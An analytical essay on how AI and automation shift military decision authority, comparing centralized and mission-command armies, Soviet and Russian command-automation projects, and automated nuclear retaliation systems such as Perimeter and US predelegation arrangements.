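The software supplies *p*, but someone has to set *B* and *C* because they express what the army and its government care about. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *B* is 10. On an empty road, where the harm from a mistake (*C*) is 10, the expected benefit of firing is 8 and the expected harm is 2, so the drone should fire. Beside a clinic, where *C* is 90, the expected harm rises to 18, so the drone should hold its fire even though the prediction is the same.

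If headquarters can list in advance everything that changes *C*, it can write the values into the software, and one general's judgment will govern thousands of shots. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to concentrate decisions at the top. But if *C* depends on things nobody foresaw, such as a clinic that opened yesterday, someone with local knowledge must supply the judgment each time, and authority moves downward. They draw the same distinction in medicine. A machine that makes the diagnosis leaves the doctor little to decide when there is one clear treatment, but the doctor still has to choose for illnesses like diabetes and depression, where the right treatment varies with the patient.

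They combine the difficulty of the judgment with the amount of data to show where machines should do well:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgment settled in advance** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon mistakes its target |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

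They think military operations mostly involve poor data and difficult judgment. Lindsay gives a reason in a later paper, *The More Dismal Science* (2024). Businesses use AI where currencies, contracts and courts keep things orderly, but war has no such institutions.

The 2020 argument treats AI as a tool for prediction, but Matei and Reed describe newer AI agents that also compare possible plans by risk, timing and use of resources, then rank them. A ranking requires weights, such as how much extra risk an hour saved is worth, so the software already includes some judgment when a commander sees the list. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, still holds that AI cannot be relied on for judgment. But the distinction between prediction and judgment matters for command even if machines become very good at weighing outcomes, because an army must still decide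 whose priorities they apply. A centralized army would have headquarters choose the weights, while one with mission command would leave more of them to the unit.

### Why a centralized army might automate more

Centralized command works badly when subordinates misread an order, delay it or improvise. Software that applies a fixed rule avoids these failures if it works as designed. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's phrase, "the commander commands, and the machines faithfully execute". They also expect AI to help with whatever bureaucracies already do well. An army with detailed written procedures may therefore have more material ready to automate than one that keeps its know-how in officers' heads. Jensen and Kwon's plan to gather shared experience as data suggests that the US Army still has much of its know-how to record.

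But a clear rule can't make up for poor data. Headquarters may specify exactly which vehicles to attack even though its sensors can't reliably tell them apart. Goldfarb and Lindsay consider this combination risky. An army used to settling judgments in advance may be especially prone to automating such tasks by mistake, because they look ready for automation on paper.

An intelligent enemy can also adopt tactics that were missing from the software's training data, or feed the software false data. A captain's mistake endangers her own company, but a wrong rule in shared software affects every unit that uses it until someone corrects it. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore want junior leaders who can notice such failures and reprogram systems at the front. They ask whether China's military has the technical skill, flexibility and operational experience to make AI work in wartime. A centralized army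 could be more willing to automate than a mission-command army and still get worse results.

The sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents suggests that neither centralized nor decentralized command may suit military AI. As Johnson explains it, a complex system generally needs decentralized responses because it fails in ways nobody planned for. A tightly coupled system needs central control because a failure spreads before people can react. Johnson regards AI algorithms as tightly coupled and war as complex, so an army that relies on AI needs both at once.

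Centralized armies may also automate selectively, since headquarters has much more reason to let software replace a crew's discretion than its own. An army with mission command might buy the same software and automate a similar number of tasks, but let junior leaders choose the settings.

### The temptation to micromanage

The US Army's 1905 regulations told commanders to avoid detailed instructions when the situation might change before their orders arrived. Instant communication weakens that reason for leaving decisions to subordinates. Radio let German generals direct their subordinates more closely in the Second World War, and AI could let commanders go further by sorting more reports than any staff could read.

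Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) describes the temptation to run operations from an all-seeing headquarters. It cites experts who warned that the chaos of war favours local initiative, where the democratic West might have an edge over China. That edge would depend on Western generals resisting the temptation. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that senior leaders have been able to intervene in tactical targeting for decades. They also have a motive, because a junior leader's actions can have political consequences. General Charles Krulak coined the term "strategic corporal" for such a leader in 1999. His remedy was to train corporals to use good judgment, but a general who fears a scandal may prefer to make the corporal's decision himself, becoming what Johnson calls a "tactical general".

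Matei and Reed accept that better information can tempt commanders to hover over every tactical decision. They think careful design can prevent it. In their view, mission command depends on an uneven flow of information, with abundant detail going up from the field and brief guidance coming down. AI would support this in two steps:

1. *Condensation* turns raw video, reports and other data into an organized database that shows how people, places and events are connected.
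2. *Distillation* selects from it what a particular commander needs. Instead of 40 reports about collapsed bridges, a battalion commander would get one message that the main supply route is cut, with a recommended alternative.

In a simulation at the US Military Academy, AI decision aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. The result doesn't show whether a lieutenant or a general made the decision, or whether the general would have stayed out of it.

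The same design could serve either style of command. Headquarters keeps the full picture and the captain gets an extract, so whoever sets the filter influences what she can decide. If it leaves out the ford, she may never consider crossing there. Johnson cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell's warning that a system that selects what people see, without disclosing what it left out, gains power over their "cognitive intake". Matei and Reed discuss a French design in which commanders and their staffs choose three to five questions for the system to track. This would protect a captain's independence much more if she chose the questions herself than if a higher headquarters chose them.

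Matei and Reed also propose measuring trust by how often commanders adopt the software's recommendations. A high rate could mean that the advice is good, or that people have stopped checking it. Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, whom they cite, warn that automation bias could leave AI systems effectively commanding human teams. Junior officers would then lose discretion to the software rather than to their superiors.

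### When communications fail

Large headquarters are also at risk in war. Breaking Defense quotes a US Army general who called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts", and Russia lost a series of generals there to precision strikes. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that Chinese cyber, electronic and long-range attacks would make traditional centralized staffs vulnerable, and recommends smaller staffs that use AI.

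Local software can help a unit keep working after it loses contact. In a 2025 US Air Force thesis, Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald argues that subordinates can act independently when AI gives them a shared picture of the battle. That works only while the picture reaches them or their own equipment can maintain it. Matei and Reed claim a related advantage for distillation, since a short message can get through a weak connection when full video cannot.

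The danger of losing contact also makes it harder to compare armed forces. According to Kikuchi's *Mission Command in Networked Forces*, the US Navy and Air Force, which critics had accused of centralizing too much, formally adopted mission command partly because they expected China to disrupt their communications. The same danger gives armed forces a reason to buy weapons that keep working without a link to their operators. A force might therefore adopt both mission command and autonomous weapons without either causing the other.

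Burdette and colleagues (2026) considered whether AI would centralize or decentralize command in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, written for RAND, a research organization that often advises the US government. They recommended that the US military look for uses of AI that take advantage of mission command. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they reasoned that AI can relieve a shortage of brainpower, but even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have, and forward units and headquarters would still know different things. For example, a captain at the front can see whether a ford is passable, while headquarters knows whether reinforcements are coming.

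More computing power would not close the gap either. Combining data from many sensors into one picture is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method guarantees a quick solution in every case. An enemy can make the task harder with decoys and fake radio traffic. RAND's researchers therefore expect a continued mix in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them, rather than a single AI general or a mass of swarms acting on their own.

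This is mainly an argument about what works best in battle. A ruler who fears his officers may keep decisions at the top anyway and accept the losses. The argument is also weaker for tasks where headquarters can see nearly everything the local unit sees, such as tracking a missile over open sea. It also does not settle whether people or machines make the local decisions. If a drone loses contact and has authority to continue its attack, the decision has moved away from headquarters, and it has also moved from a person to software.

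### What each view predicts

The two views of command style lead to different predictions about the armed forces whose records are most useful for testing them. The table lists these predictions, assuming the forces have comparable equipment.

| Case | If trust in people carries over to machines | If software mainly serves headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet and Russian troop control | Commanders are as wary of automation as of initiative | Headquarters invests heavily in automation and keeps control of its rules |
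| Nuclear command | Moscow and Washington both delegate little, because both centralize it | Both automate the steps that carry out a central decision |
| Air defence | American crews use automatic modes more freely than Iraqi or North Vietnamese crews | The more centralized force fires automatically more often, within limits set from above |
| China | Delegation stays limited unless mission command takes hold | Delegation grows quickly, but junior officers cannot change the limits |
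| Israel | Units readily adopt targeting software and set their own thresholds | Use grows fastest where headquarters sets the thresholds |
| Ukraine and Russia | Ukraine's more decentralized units delegate more than its Soviet-style ones | Russia delegates more than Ukraine |
| United States | Units that practise mission command delegate more than tightly controlled ones | Tightly controlled units, such as air-defence crews, delegate more |

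Testing whether AI changes command itself requires a comparison over time. If a shared picture of the battlefield encourages micromanagement, higher-ranking officers should approve more of the attacks after a force acquires one. If local software strengthens junior leaders, units should make more decisions themselves, especially when the enemy jams their communications. Comparing units within one army is particularly useful for all these questions, because the units share a government and usually the same budget and suppliers. The units compared must also face similar danger, since a unit under constant jamming may turn to autonomous weapons whatever its style of command.

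## Soviet and Russian automation of troop control

The Soviet armed forces gave junior officers little freedom and, from the early 1960s, tried to computerize command. Russia resumed the work in 2000 and has not finished it. The plans, trials and complaints from those sixty years show how a centralized army in an autocracy wanted to divide decisions between commanders and computers. Much of the Soviet evidence is unusually candid because officers wrote it for one another, in secret lectures and journals that the CIA later obtained and translated.

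### What troop control meant

Troop control was the Soviet term for nearly everything a commander and his staff do: gathering information, deciding, planning, giving orders and checking that subordinates carry them out. Snyder (1987), in *Soviet Troop Control and the Power Distribution*, quotes its principles from the official dictionary. Under these principles, one person commands and is personally responsible for the decision. Control is centralized, but subordinates may show initiative in choosing how to carry out their mission.

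Kern (1981), in *Soviet Command and Control in an Historical Context*, found that initiative in Soviet military writing meant carrying out the superior's plan well and never changing it. This is much narrower than initiative under mission command, though the two look similar on paper. Kern retells an article from the army newspaper *Red Star* about a lieutenant whose convoy reached a flooded stretch of road. His commander had told him to act as circumstances required, and fresh tracks showed a way round, but he kept to the prescribed route and got stuck. The article criticized him for lacking initiative, but it also criticized another lieutenant for trying out his own training method without approval.

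Soviet officers also did much of their planning by calculation. They used tables of norms, such as how many shells destroy a given target, and nomograms, which are charts on which an officer lays a ruler across the known values to read off an unknown one. They compared the two sides through the "correlation of forces and means", which adjusts the count of weapons for training, terrain, morale and other factors to estimate the probability of success. Russian officers still work this way, according to McDermott and Bartles (2020), in *The Russian Military Decision-Making Process & Automated Command and Control*. For example, if a regiment must move 600 tonnes of shells and has 40 trucks that carry 5 tonnes each, it needs three trips, and the answer is the same whether an officer or a computer calculates it. An army that plans with thousands of such calculations therefore has a lot of work that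 a computer could do.

The project was based on cybernetics, the study of how machines and organizations use information to control their actions. Military cybernetics treated an army as a control system, with reports flowing up and orders flowing down. Kern thinks the Communist Party's political directorate in the armed forces accepted cybernetics more readily as its potential for control became clearer.

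### A shortage of minutes

In 1963 Marshal Matvei Zakharov, who headed the General Staff for most of that decade, complained that troop control had improved only slightly since the Second World War while weapons had advanced much further. His article, translated in the CIA's *Raising Troop Control to the Level of Modern Requirements* (1975), asked for both more centralization and more initiative from subordinates. He wanted generals to stop holding long conferences and writing long orders, because a nuclear war would leave no time for them. The headquarters of a front, a wartime group of several armies, had 1,300 people.

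Two teachers at the General Staff Academy, Major General Anureyev and Colonel Khabarov, put the problem as an inequality in a 1968 lecture, available in English as the CIA's *Principles of the Automation and Mechanization of Troop Control* (1976):

*T*con + *T*act ≤ *T*crit

*T*con is the time headquarters spends collecting information, deciding and sending orders. *T*act is the time the troops need to carry the orders out, and *T*crit is the time after which the orders no longer fit the situation. The lecturers applied these terms to a retaliatory missile strike. Their figures imply that radar would give about 15 minutes' warning of an American Polaris missile. Newer Soviet missiles took 3 minutes to launch, which left 12 minutes for everything else. Older ones took 20 minutes, so they would have been too late even if headquarters had decided instantly. The Soviet Union later built a partly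 automatic system, Perimeter, for retaliation after an attack.

Ground forces had a similar problem. Colonel Yu. Chernyshev calculated that American nuclear artillery would stay in one position for five minutes and a Lance missile for 20 to 25. In exercises, a division needed one to two hours to compile a full situation report after a simulated nuclear strike, and a front needed four to five. These deadlines gave any army facing nuclear missiles a reason to automate, whatever its politics or command style.

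### What the commander kept

In their lecture, Anureyev and Khabarov distinguished between "automatic" and "automated" control. In an automatic system, people only monitor, which they allowed for weapons and equipment but not for commanding large units. In an automated system, the commander remains the main factor and the machine helps him.

| Task | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding missiles and interceptor aircraft | The machine, while people monitor | Speed, height and position are easy to express as numbers |
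| Collecting, sorting, displaying and sending reports | Mainly the machine | District staffs spent up to 70 to 80 per cent of their time on paperwork |
| Calculating supplies, radiation levels and the allocation of warheads | The machine, on problems that officers set | Staffs can compare several plans in the time available |
| Deciding on the operation | The commander | A decision is more than the sum of its calculations |

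Their main reason for the last row was that a large staff has too many connections between its parts for anyone to write down as rules. They also valued a commander's logic, intuition and will. The principle that one person answers for each decision also supports this, since a commander could hardly answer personally for a decision the computer had made.

Soviet writers did not always keep to this division. In 1963 Zakharov wrote that computers would collate the data and "automatically find the optimal variant for the decision". But in a 1970 article, translated in the CIA's *The Status of Electronic Computer Equipment and Ways to Increase the Effectiveness* (1975), he stressed that computers do not replace the creative work of commanders and staffs.

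The computers of the time were far from able to find optimal plans. The Leningrad Military District, a regional peacetime command, tested a system called OPYT for two years. It solved routine problems 3.1 times faster than people working by hand. In exercises, an answer usually took 60 to 90 minutes. The computer was calculating for only about 5 per cent of that time, and officers and telegraphers spent the rest preparing, sending and entering the data.

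### The dispute over levels

General P. Kurochkin of the communications troops concluded from the Leningrad trial that an integrated system designed for war would cost too much and take too long. He proposed instead to put a civilian computer, the Minsk-22, in the headquarters of fronts and armies and connect it through existing communications. Five colonels answered him in a secret journal in 1968. Their replies appear in English in *Speeding Up the Automation of Control Processes in Ground Forces Formations* (Kolgushkin, Chernyshev and colleagues, 1976).

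A. Kolgushkin objected that working three times faster would not let Soviet missiles strike before the enemy's. Striking first would require sending and processing reports 20 to 30 times faster. Chernyshev used mathematical models to compare options for automation. Automating only headquarters' calculations, while people still handled the reports, shortened the whole control cycle by just 16 per cent. Troops could start fighting three to four times sooner if automation began at the battalion than if it began at the army's staff and divisions only sent in data.

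According to F. Malenko, existing wire links garbled about one character in 1,000 and radio at least one in 100, but an automated system could tolerate only one in 10,000 to 100,000. A person can guess a misspelt word in an ordinary message, but a wrong digit in coded data can produce a wrong answer that nobody notices. P. Sagaydak blamed poor organization, since no single body directed the work and some of the equipment was incompatible. He thought the money spent without coordination over the previous ten years could have paid for much of an integrated system.

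B. Khabarov, probably the same officer who gave the lecture, was the most sympathetic to Kurochkin. Allocating people in a district's mobilization plan took 30 officers two months or more, but a computer could do it in eight to ten hours. He saw no reason to give up such gains while waiting for a better system, though he too eventually wanted an integrated one.

Extending automation to the battalion would have strengthened centralized command, because a battalion's device would send information up and bring orders down. The colonels who wanted automation in the lower ranks were not asking for more freedom for those ranks. Chernyshev measured success by how quickly troops acted on the army commander's decision.

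In practice, headquarters had priority for automation. A ministerial directive of September 1967 ordered Minsk-22 computers for all military districts by 1970. Zakharov's 1970 article put the General Staff and the main staffs of the services first. He admitted that different computers could not easily exchange data and that some problems were out of date before programmers finished solving them.

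### Control without a connection

Kern describes a plan for "algorithmic control" set out in open Soviet publications of the 1970s. In peacetime, officers and mathematicians would work out solutions to standard battle situations. In war, a commander would find the stored situation closest to his own, by hand or with a computer, and apply its solution. Soviet writers assumed that each tactical problem had a best answer, so two commanders with the same data should reach the same decision.

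Kern concluded that superiors could keep control of their forces this way even when communications failed. The captain in the earlier example, whose bridge was destroyed, had to work out what her superior would want. Under algorithmic control, headquarters would have listed the loss of the bridge as a possibility and prescribed a response in advance, so her unit would have kept following the centre's plan while out of contact.

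Such programs are weakest in situations that nobody listed in advance. One Soviet author, Kalashnikov, warned that a program given an unfamiliar problem would still return a solution, taken from the closest case on record. Officers therefore had to know the program's limits, and other writers insisted that the commander adapt its answer to the circumstances. Some commanders distrusted the machines, and military writers urged them to have more faith.

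Kern was an American army captain writing during the Cold War, and he relied on translations of openly published work, so his thesis is good evidence of what Soviet theorists hoped for but not of what regiments did. He linked the distrust of independent officers to the Party's fear that a popular commander might lead a coup. He noted an exception in air defence, where Soviet doctrine allowed local units to act on their own when warning was short. He suggested that leaders could accept this because air-defence algorithms were already advanced. If so, they were willing to loosen their control over local officers once they had reliable rules to replace it.

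### Akatsiya-M and YeSU-TZ

Russia's later systems follow the Soviet plan closely. Akatsiya dates from the mid-1990s and linked the General Staff to the military districts, according to the blog russiandefpolicy, but it was of limited use without a system for lower-level troops. In 2000 President Putin ordered one, the Unified System for Command and Control at the Tactical Level (YeSU-TZ). Generals at Akatsiya stations would command divisions and brigades, and brigade commanders would use the tactical system to direct battalions and companies in real time.

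McDermott and Bartles describe tablets for platoons and squads and laptops for companies and above, all showing friendly and enemy positions on a map. Units enter their losses, ammunition, fuel and morale, and the system adds up the figures for each higher headquarters. An updated version, Akatsiya-M, does similar work for armies and corps and connects them to the National Defence Management Centre in Moscow. Analysts at the research organization CNA, cited in The Strategist's *What’s happened to Russia’s much-vaunted battlefield AI?*, found that the centre was meant to receive information from the lowest units.

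YeSU-TZ had trouble from the start. In brigade tests in 2010, soldiers found its displays too complicated, and officials worried that it would not survive combat. The next year, Lieutenant General Sergei Skokov, once considered close to the military reforms, reportedly criticized the system after trials with the 5th Motorized Rifle Brigade (McDermott, 2011, *Russian Automated Command and Control*). The large Kavkaz exercise in 2012 exposed more than 200 flaws. The official report attributed 160 of them to human error, which may mean poor training, a confusing design, or both.

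The General Staff recommended cancelling the contract, but the senior official Dmitry Rogozin won the manufacturers more time. No ground forces brigade was to use the system before 2015, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia’s Armed Forces Await Automated Command and Control—In 2015*. Equipping one brigade cost about 8 billion roubles (then $123 million), and industry could equip three brigades a year. The airborne forces had their own system, Andromeda-D, which made it harder to share data with the ground troops beside them. Sagaydak had complained of the same kind of incompatibility in 1968.

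### Claims of speed before 2022

The defence ministry judged a new round of tests in 2016 a success, and some Western analysts began to think that Russia had overtaken NATO. McDermott and Bartles attributed this to command style as much as to software. An American staff develops several plans and the commander chooses one. A Russian commander makes the plan himself, usually by picking a manoeuvre his troops have rehearsed, and a small staff checks the numbers. Computers can speed up those checks more than they can speed up an American staff's discussion. Russian planners estimated that the best foreign armies needed eight hours to produce a battle plan, and they aimed to produce one in under six.

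In 2019, the Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Moscow Showcases Breakthrough in Automated Command and Control* reported that a new program, tested that September in the exercise Tsentr, could collect data from every service and within seconds give a commander several plans ranked by their chance of success. The commander could tell it to prioritize speed, casualties or supplies. The article concluded that Russian command was already faster than that of its potential adversaries. It relied largely on the newspaper *Izvestia* and the Russian experts quoted there, and described no test against a NATO headquarters or under enemy jamming.

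McDermott and Bartles were more cautious. Only part of the force had the equipment, and they expected full integration between 2025 and 2030. They noted that Russian officers usually wait for complete information before they start planning, so cutting off their data might delay them more than it would delay Americans.

Their doubts proved justified. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, which uses a different English name for YeSU-TZ, cites field reports of unreliable data links, uneven integration between units and poor resistance to jamming. Front-line troops in Ukraine came to rely on commercial and volunteer-made software, especially for drones, and the ministry shifted from one all-inclusive system to programs for particular tasks.

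### Delegation or a tighter grip

Soviet and Russian planners mostly wanted decision support for their headquarters. They delegated calculation and report handling to machines, but only in weapons did they want machines to act while people just monitored them. Even so, the ranked plans that the 2019 program offered already contained some of its designers' judgment, as any ranked list does.

The design mainly favours superiors. Information flows up from the squad, and McDermott and Bartles think the nomograms that staffs use come from a high level, possibly the General Staff. This fits the prediction that a centralized army will invest heavily in automation and keep control of its rules. But a shared digital map is weak evidence on its own, because the US Army had fielded a very similar one earlier while teaching mission command. The Russian approach differs in how much of the plan comes from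 standard formulas and drills.

The Soviet services automated to very different degrees. By 1968 the rocket forces, air force, navy and air defence had many specialized systems in operation, while the ground forces were still arguing about the Minsk-22 computer. All of them served the same rulers under the same doctrine, so neither centralization nor autocracy explains the difference. The services that automated first had less time to react and dealt with things that were easier to measure.

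Technical weakness explains why the integrated system never worked as planned, but not why planners reserved the decision for the commander even in the finished system they imagined. Computers have improved enormously since 1968, yet CSIS still finds that Russian doctrine treats AI as support and leaves formal authority with people. This suggests a real preference for keeping decisions with people, though it is largely untested because few Russian commanders have had software good enough to tempt them to accept its plan without checking.

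The weakness may be partly political. CSIS blames organization more than technology: state institutes good at building missiles but slow at developing software, developers who learn what users need from paper questionnaires, and no clear owner for the data. ECFR's *Brass tacks* argues that the Russian state secured the military's obedience but often hampered its development, which is close to Talmadge's account of coup-proofing.

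The ministry's newest attempt is Svod, a program for tactical commanders that it announced in August 2025. According to United24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called Svod*, Forbes described it as a way to compensate for rigid command, slow decisions and a shortage of experienced junior officers. Its effect on command will depend on whether a lieutenant may reject its advice without asking his superior.

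## Automating nuclear retaliation in Moscow and Washington

Soviet planners wanted computers to advise generals and people to make the decisions, but an enemy's nuclear first strike could kill those people. American leaders faced the same danger. Blair (2014), in *MAD Fiction*, discusses declassified American studies, all of which found that a small number of Soviet warheads could kill American leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. A missile from a Soviet submarine near the coast could hit Washington in about six minutes. Both governments therefore had to decide in advance who or what would order retaliation if their leaders died.

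### Always and never

A nuclear weapon should always fire when the proper authority orders it and never fire otherwise. Peter Feaver called the tension between these aims the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), his book on civilian control of American nuclear weapons. For example, a lock that stops a rogue crew from launching may also stop a loyal crew whose headquarters was destroyed before it could send the code.

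Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose each officer independently obeys a valid launch order 95 per cent of the time and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching without one. If two officers must act together, a valid order succeeds only about 90 per cent of the time, but the chance of an unauthorized launch falls to one in a million. If either officer can launch alone, a valid order succeeds 99.75 per cent of the time, but the chance of an unauthorized launch rises to about 1 in 500.

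Locks and two-person rules guard against unauthorized launch by requiring several people to act together. Predelegation, which gives subordinates advance authority to launch under stated conditions, allows retaliation without a new order from the leader. Automation might serve both aims because it doesn't rely on people who could hesitate or rebel, but a machine can misclassify something harmless as an attack.

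Soviet designers took the risk of unauthorized launch very seriously. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reports that they studied how many people should take part in a launch decision and aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Early Soviet missiles stood on duty without warheads, which a separate branch of the defence ministry kept in storage. From the second half of the 1960s, crews had missiles in silos with warheads attached, and control came to depend on who could send the launch order.

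### How Perimeter works

Perimeter is a Soviet system for ordering retaliation when the leadership can no longer do so. Western writers often call it Dead Hand. The Soviet Union deployed it within two years of a famous false alarm in 1983, according to Engadget's *Hitting the Books*. Podvig, Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, and Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, each describe parts of it, which fit together as follows:

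1. **Activation.** In peacetime, the equipment physically cannot pass on a launch order. After a warning, political and military leaders confer on a secure line. If they agree, they send a "preliminary command", which opens the communication channels and authorizes a reserve command post to act if certain conditions hold.
2. **Sensing.** Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors check whether nuclear weapons have exploded on Soviet territory.
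3. **Contact.** The system checks its link to the leadership and waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders.
4. **Transfer of authority.** If no signal comes, the authority to launch passes to a relatively junior officer in a protected bunker.
5. **Command rockets.** The launch order goes out on rockets that transmit it straight to the missile silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

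In this sequence, the machine's detection of an attack and the loss of the leaders determines who may launch, but the officer in the bunker still decides whether to do so. The arrangement also lets leaders hold off on a launch order when an alarm is uncertain. They can give the preliminary command instead, because retaliation remains possible even if they die. Depp and Scharre describe this as the purpose of the design, though they warn that it could make it easier to start a nuclear war by accident.

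Accounts conflict over whether the officer has any part in the decision. Blair writes that the Soviets built an apparatus that "automated retaliation". The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* quotes a 1993 New York Times story in which the system itself signals the rockets once it detects an attack on Moscow and loses contact with top commanders. Podvig, however, cites Soviet documents that describe full automation as an idea under discussion in the 1980s. To discourage a strike against them, leaders would have switched on the automatic mode during a "threatening period" and told the adversary they had done so. Too few top leaders supported the idea, and the system never ran that way.

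Podvig's version deserves more weight because it rests on documents from the time. But he does not know how much freedom the bunker crew had. If their orders required them to launch whenever the conditions held, they could decide little except whether to obey. According to Depp and Scharre, Russian officials called the system "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that they had improved it. Neither statement shows how today's version divides the work between people and software.

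### Predelegation, locks and relays in the United States

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) point out in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their paper, that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan predelegated launch authority in various circumstances. Blair adds that the recipients included senior and mid-grade generals and admirals. Kennedy's advisers thought Eisenhower's arrangement could easily lead to an unauthorized launch. Kennedy worried that overruling a revered general would hurt his standing with the military, so he neither renewed Eisenhower's letters nor revoked them. General Thomas Power, who commanded the strategic forces during the Cuban missile crisis, had no doubt that he could order a launch if he lost contact with the president.

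Blair thinks the Soviets avoided predelegation because their political culture demanded control from the top. But if the officer in the bunker makes the final decision, Perimeter is a narrow form of predelegation. In that case, the two countries differed mainly in the conditions they set. An American general could rely on a letter he already held, whereas the Soviet crew needed a recent command from the leadership and confirmation of nuclear explosions.

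The United States added locks to its nuclear weapons gradually and left gaps. Permissive action links, coded locks on the weapons, protected bombs in storage. When crews loaded the bombs onto bombers on alert, they disabled these locks and relied on a coded cockpit switch that controlled the bomb bay. Before 1977, underground missile crews could launch without an unlock code. After that, they needed a code, which they received as part of the launch order.

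American planners also automated some of the steps that follow a launch decision. A Minuteman squadron has fifty missiles and five launch crews. Blair explains that one two-person crew can vote to launch all fifty. If no surviving crew vetoes the vote before a timer of at least thirty minutes runs out, the missiles launch. Silence from the other crews therefore counts as consent, much as silence from Moscow counts in Perimeter as a sign that the leaders are dead.

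The United States also had command rockets, six Minuteman missiles in Missouri that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. A crew that received a launch order would record itself reading it aloud, and the rocket would broadcast the recording to other forces. The War Zone describes Perimeter as very similar. Horowitz compares Perimeter with the wider American system for emergency messages, in which a person has to start the process but machines then relay the order to commanders in the field. The Soviet design seems to have left less to people at the last step, because its rockets sent launch orders directly to the silos, while the American rockets broadcast a spoken order, apparently for crews to hear and carry out.

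### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites reported the launch of an American missile. A few minutes later it reported several more, which the system classed as a missile attack. The satellite network had formally entered service only nine months earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no fault. But the visual picture from the satellites did not confirm the launches, and he reported a false alarm.

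Petrov thought a surprise attack was unlikely even at such a tense time, and that a real one would involve many more missiles. He also knew the new system might be unreliable. Depp and Scharre also attribute his doubt to the ground radars, which had not detected any missiles. Investigators later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

In the familiar account, which Schwartz and Horowitz repeat, Petrov decided not to pass the warning on, and a different decision could have led to immediate retaliation. Podvig disputes this. The alarm apparently went to the General Staff automatically, as other alarms did fairly regularly, and Petrov's assessment followed. Podvig found no evidence that anyone there considered acting on the alarm. The most they could have done was issue the preliminary command, and a launch order would normally have waited for nuclear explosions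 on Soviet soil. He thinks the staff would probably have recognized the error without Petrov.

On this account, Petrov's judgment was one of several safeguards. Unlike the computer, he had an idea of what a real attack would look like and whether the equipment deserved trust. Other officers had used similar judgment in the mid-1970s, when a malfunction automatically ordered about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces to go on alert. All but one recognized the mistake and ignored the order.

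People caused false alarms as well. In 1978, a Soviet commander showing a radar site to a visiting Party official ran training data through the combat computer without telling his superiors, and the General Staff received a warning of a Chinese attack. The United States had a similar accident in 1979, when a backup computer sent data from a forgotten training tape to the major nuclear command centres.

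Soviet operators doubted alarms partly because they had seen so many false ones. Better software would produce fewer false alarms, so automation bias might make officers less likely to question the rare warning it did give. Software can also distort an officer's sense of the wider situation. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet program for estimating the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selective data that mostly confirmed their fears, and its biased results contributed to a nuclear scare during a NATO exercise in late 1983.

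### Regime type or fear of losing the ability to retaliate

Horowitz's argument about distrustful autocrats implies that a ruler might automate his nuclear forces for fear that his officers would refuse to launch. But Horowitz considers second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, more important. A state that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of an attack may accept the dangers of automation, but a state confident that it could retaliate has little reason to.

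He suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might find automation tempting for this reason. He also links Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers to its perceived weakness in conventional forces, which makes it rely more on nuclear weapons. Russia has been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead. By contrast, General Robin Rand, who then commanded US nuclear bombers, said in 2016 that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 for nuclear missions.

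The timing of Soviet decisions fits the second-strike explanation better than the regime explanation. In the 1970s, Soviet planners believed that many of their missiles would survive an attack because American missiles were not accurate enough to destroy them all, and they planned to retaliate only after absorbing the attack. In the early 1980s, they began preparing to launch while an attack was still under way, and they deployed Perimeter during the same period. The Soviet Union was an autocracy throughout, so regime type alone can't explain the change. Better technology may also have contributed to it.

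An American case separates the two explanations more clearly. In the 1990s, Pentagon investigators discovered that hackers could take over a radio transmitter used to send launch orders to submarines. The navy changed its procedures so that crews would no longer carry out an unexpected order immediately. Blair reports that the air force did not give Minuteman crews the same instruction, because they might lose their missiles if they delayed during a surprise attack. Both forces served the same president under the same laws, but the one with more vulnerable weapons kept relying on the electronic message.

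Politics may explain the form that each country's precautions took. Washington trusted generals with standing authority, while Moscow required a fresh command from the top before anyone else could act. This fits the prediction that an autocracy will let machines act only within limits set at the centre. But three other facts fit poorly with the idea of an autocrat using machines to avoid depending on people:

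- The Soviet leader almost certainly could not order a launch alone. Podvig believes the conference call had to include the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. An American president can decide alone.
- Soviet leaders turned down the automatic mode, which would have freed them from depending on a loyal bunker crew.
- Podvig finds that they also rejected launch on warning, which means firing on sensor data before any enemy warhead lands, as their main option. Blair disagrees and says both countries adopted it. He also says American planners assigned so many vital targets to vulnerable missiles that presidents lost any real chance to wait.

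Vulnerability therefore explains fairly well why both countries took precautions and why the Soviet ones grew. Regime type may explain who received authority to act, but comparing only two countries can't separate its effect from that of centralized command. Geography also mattered because the Soviet Union had no forward radars like the American ones, so launching on warning would have left its leaders very little time to decide.

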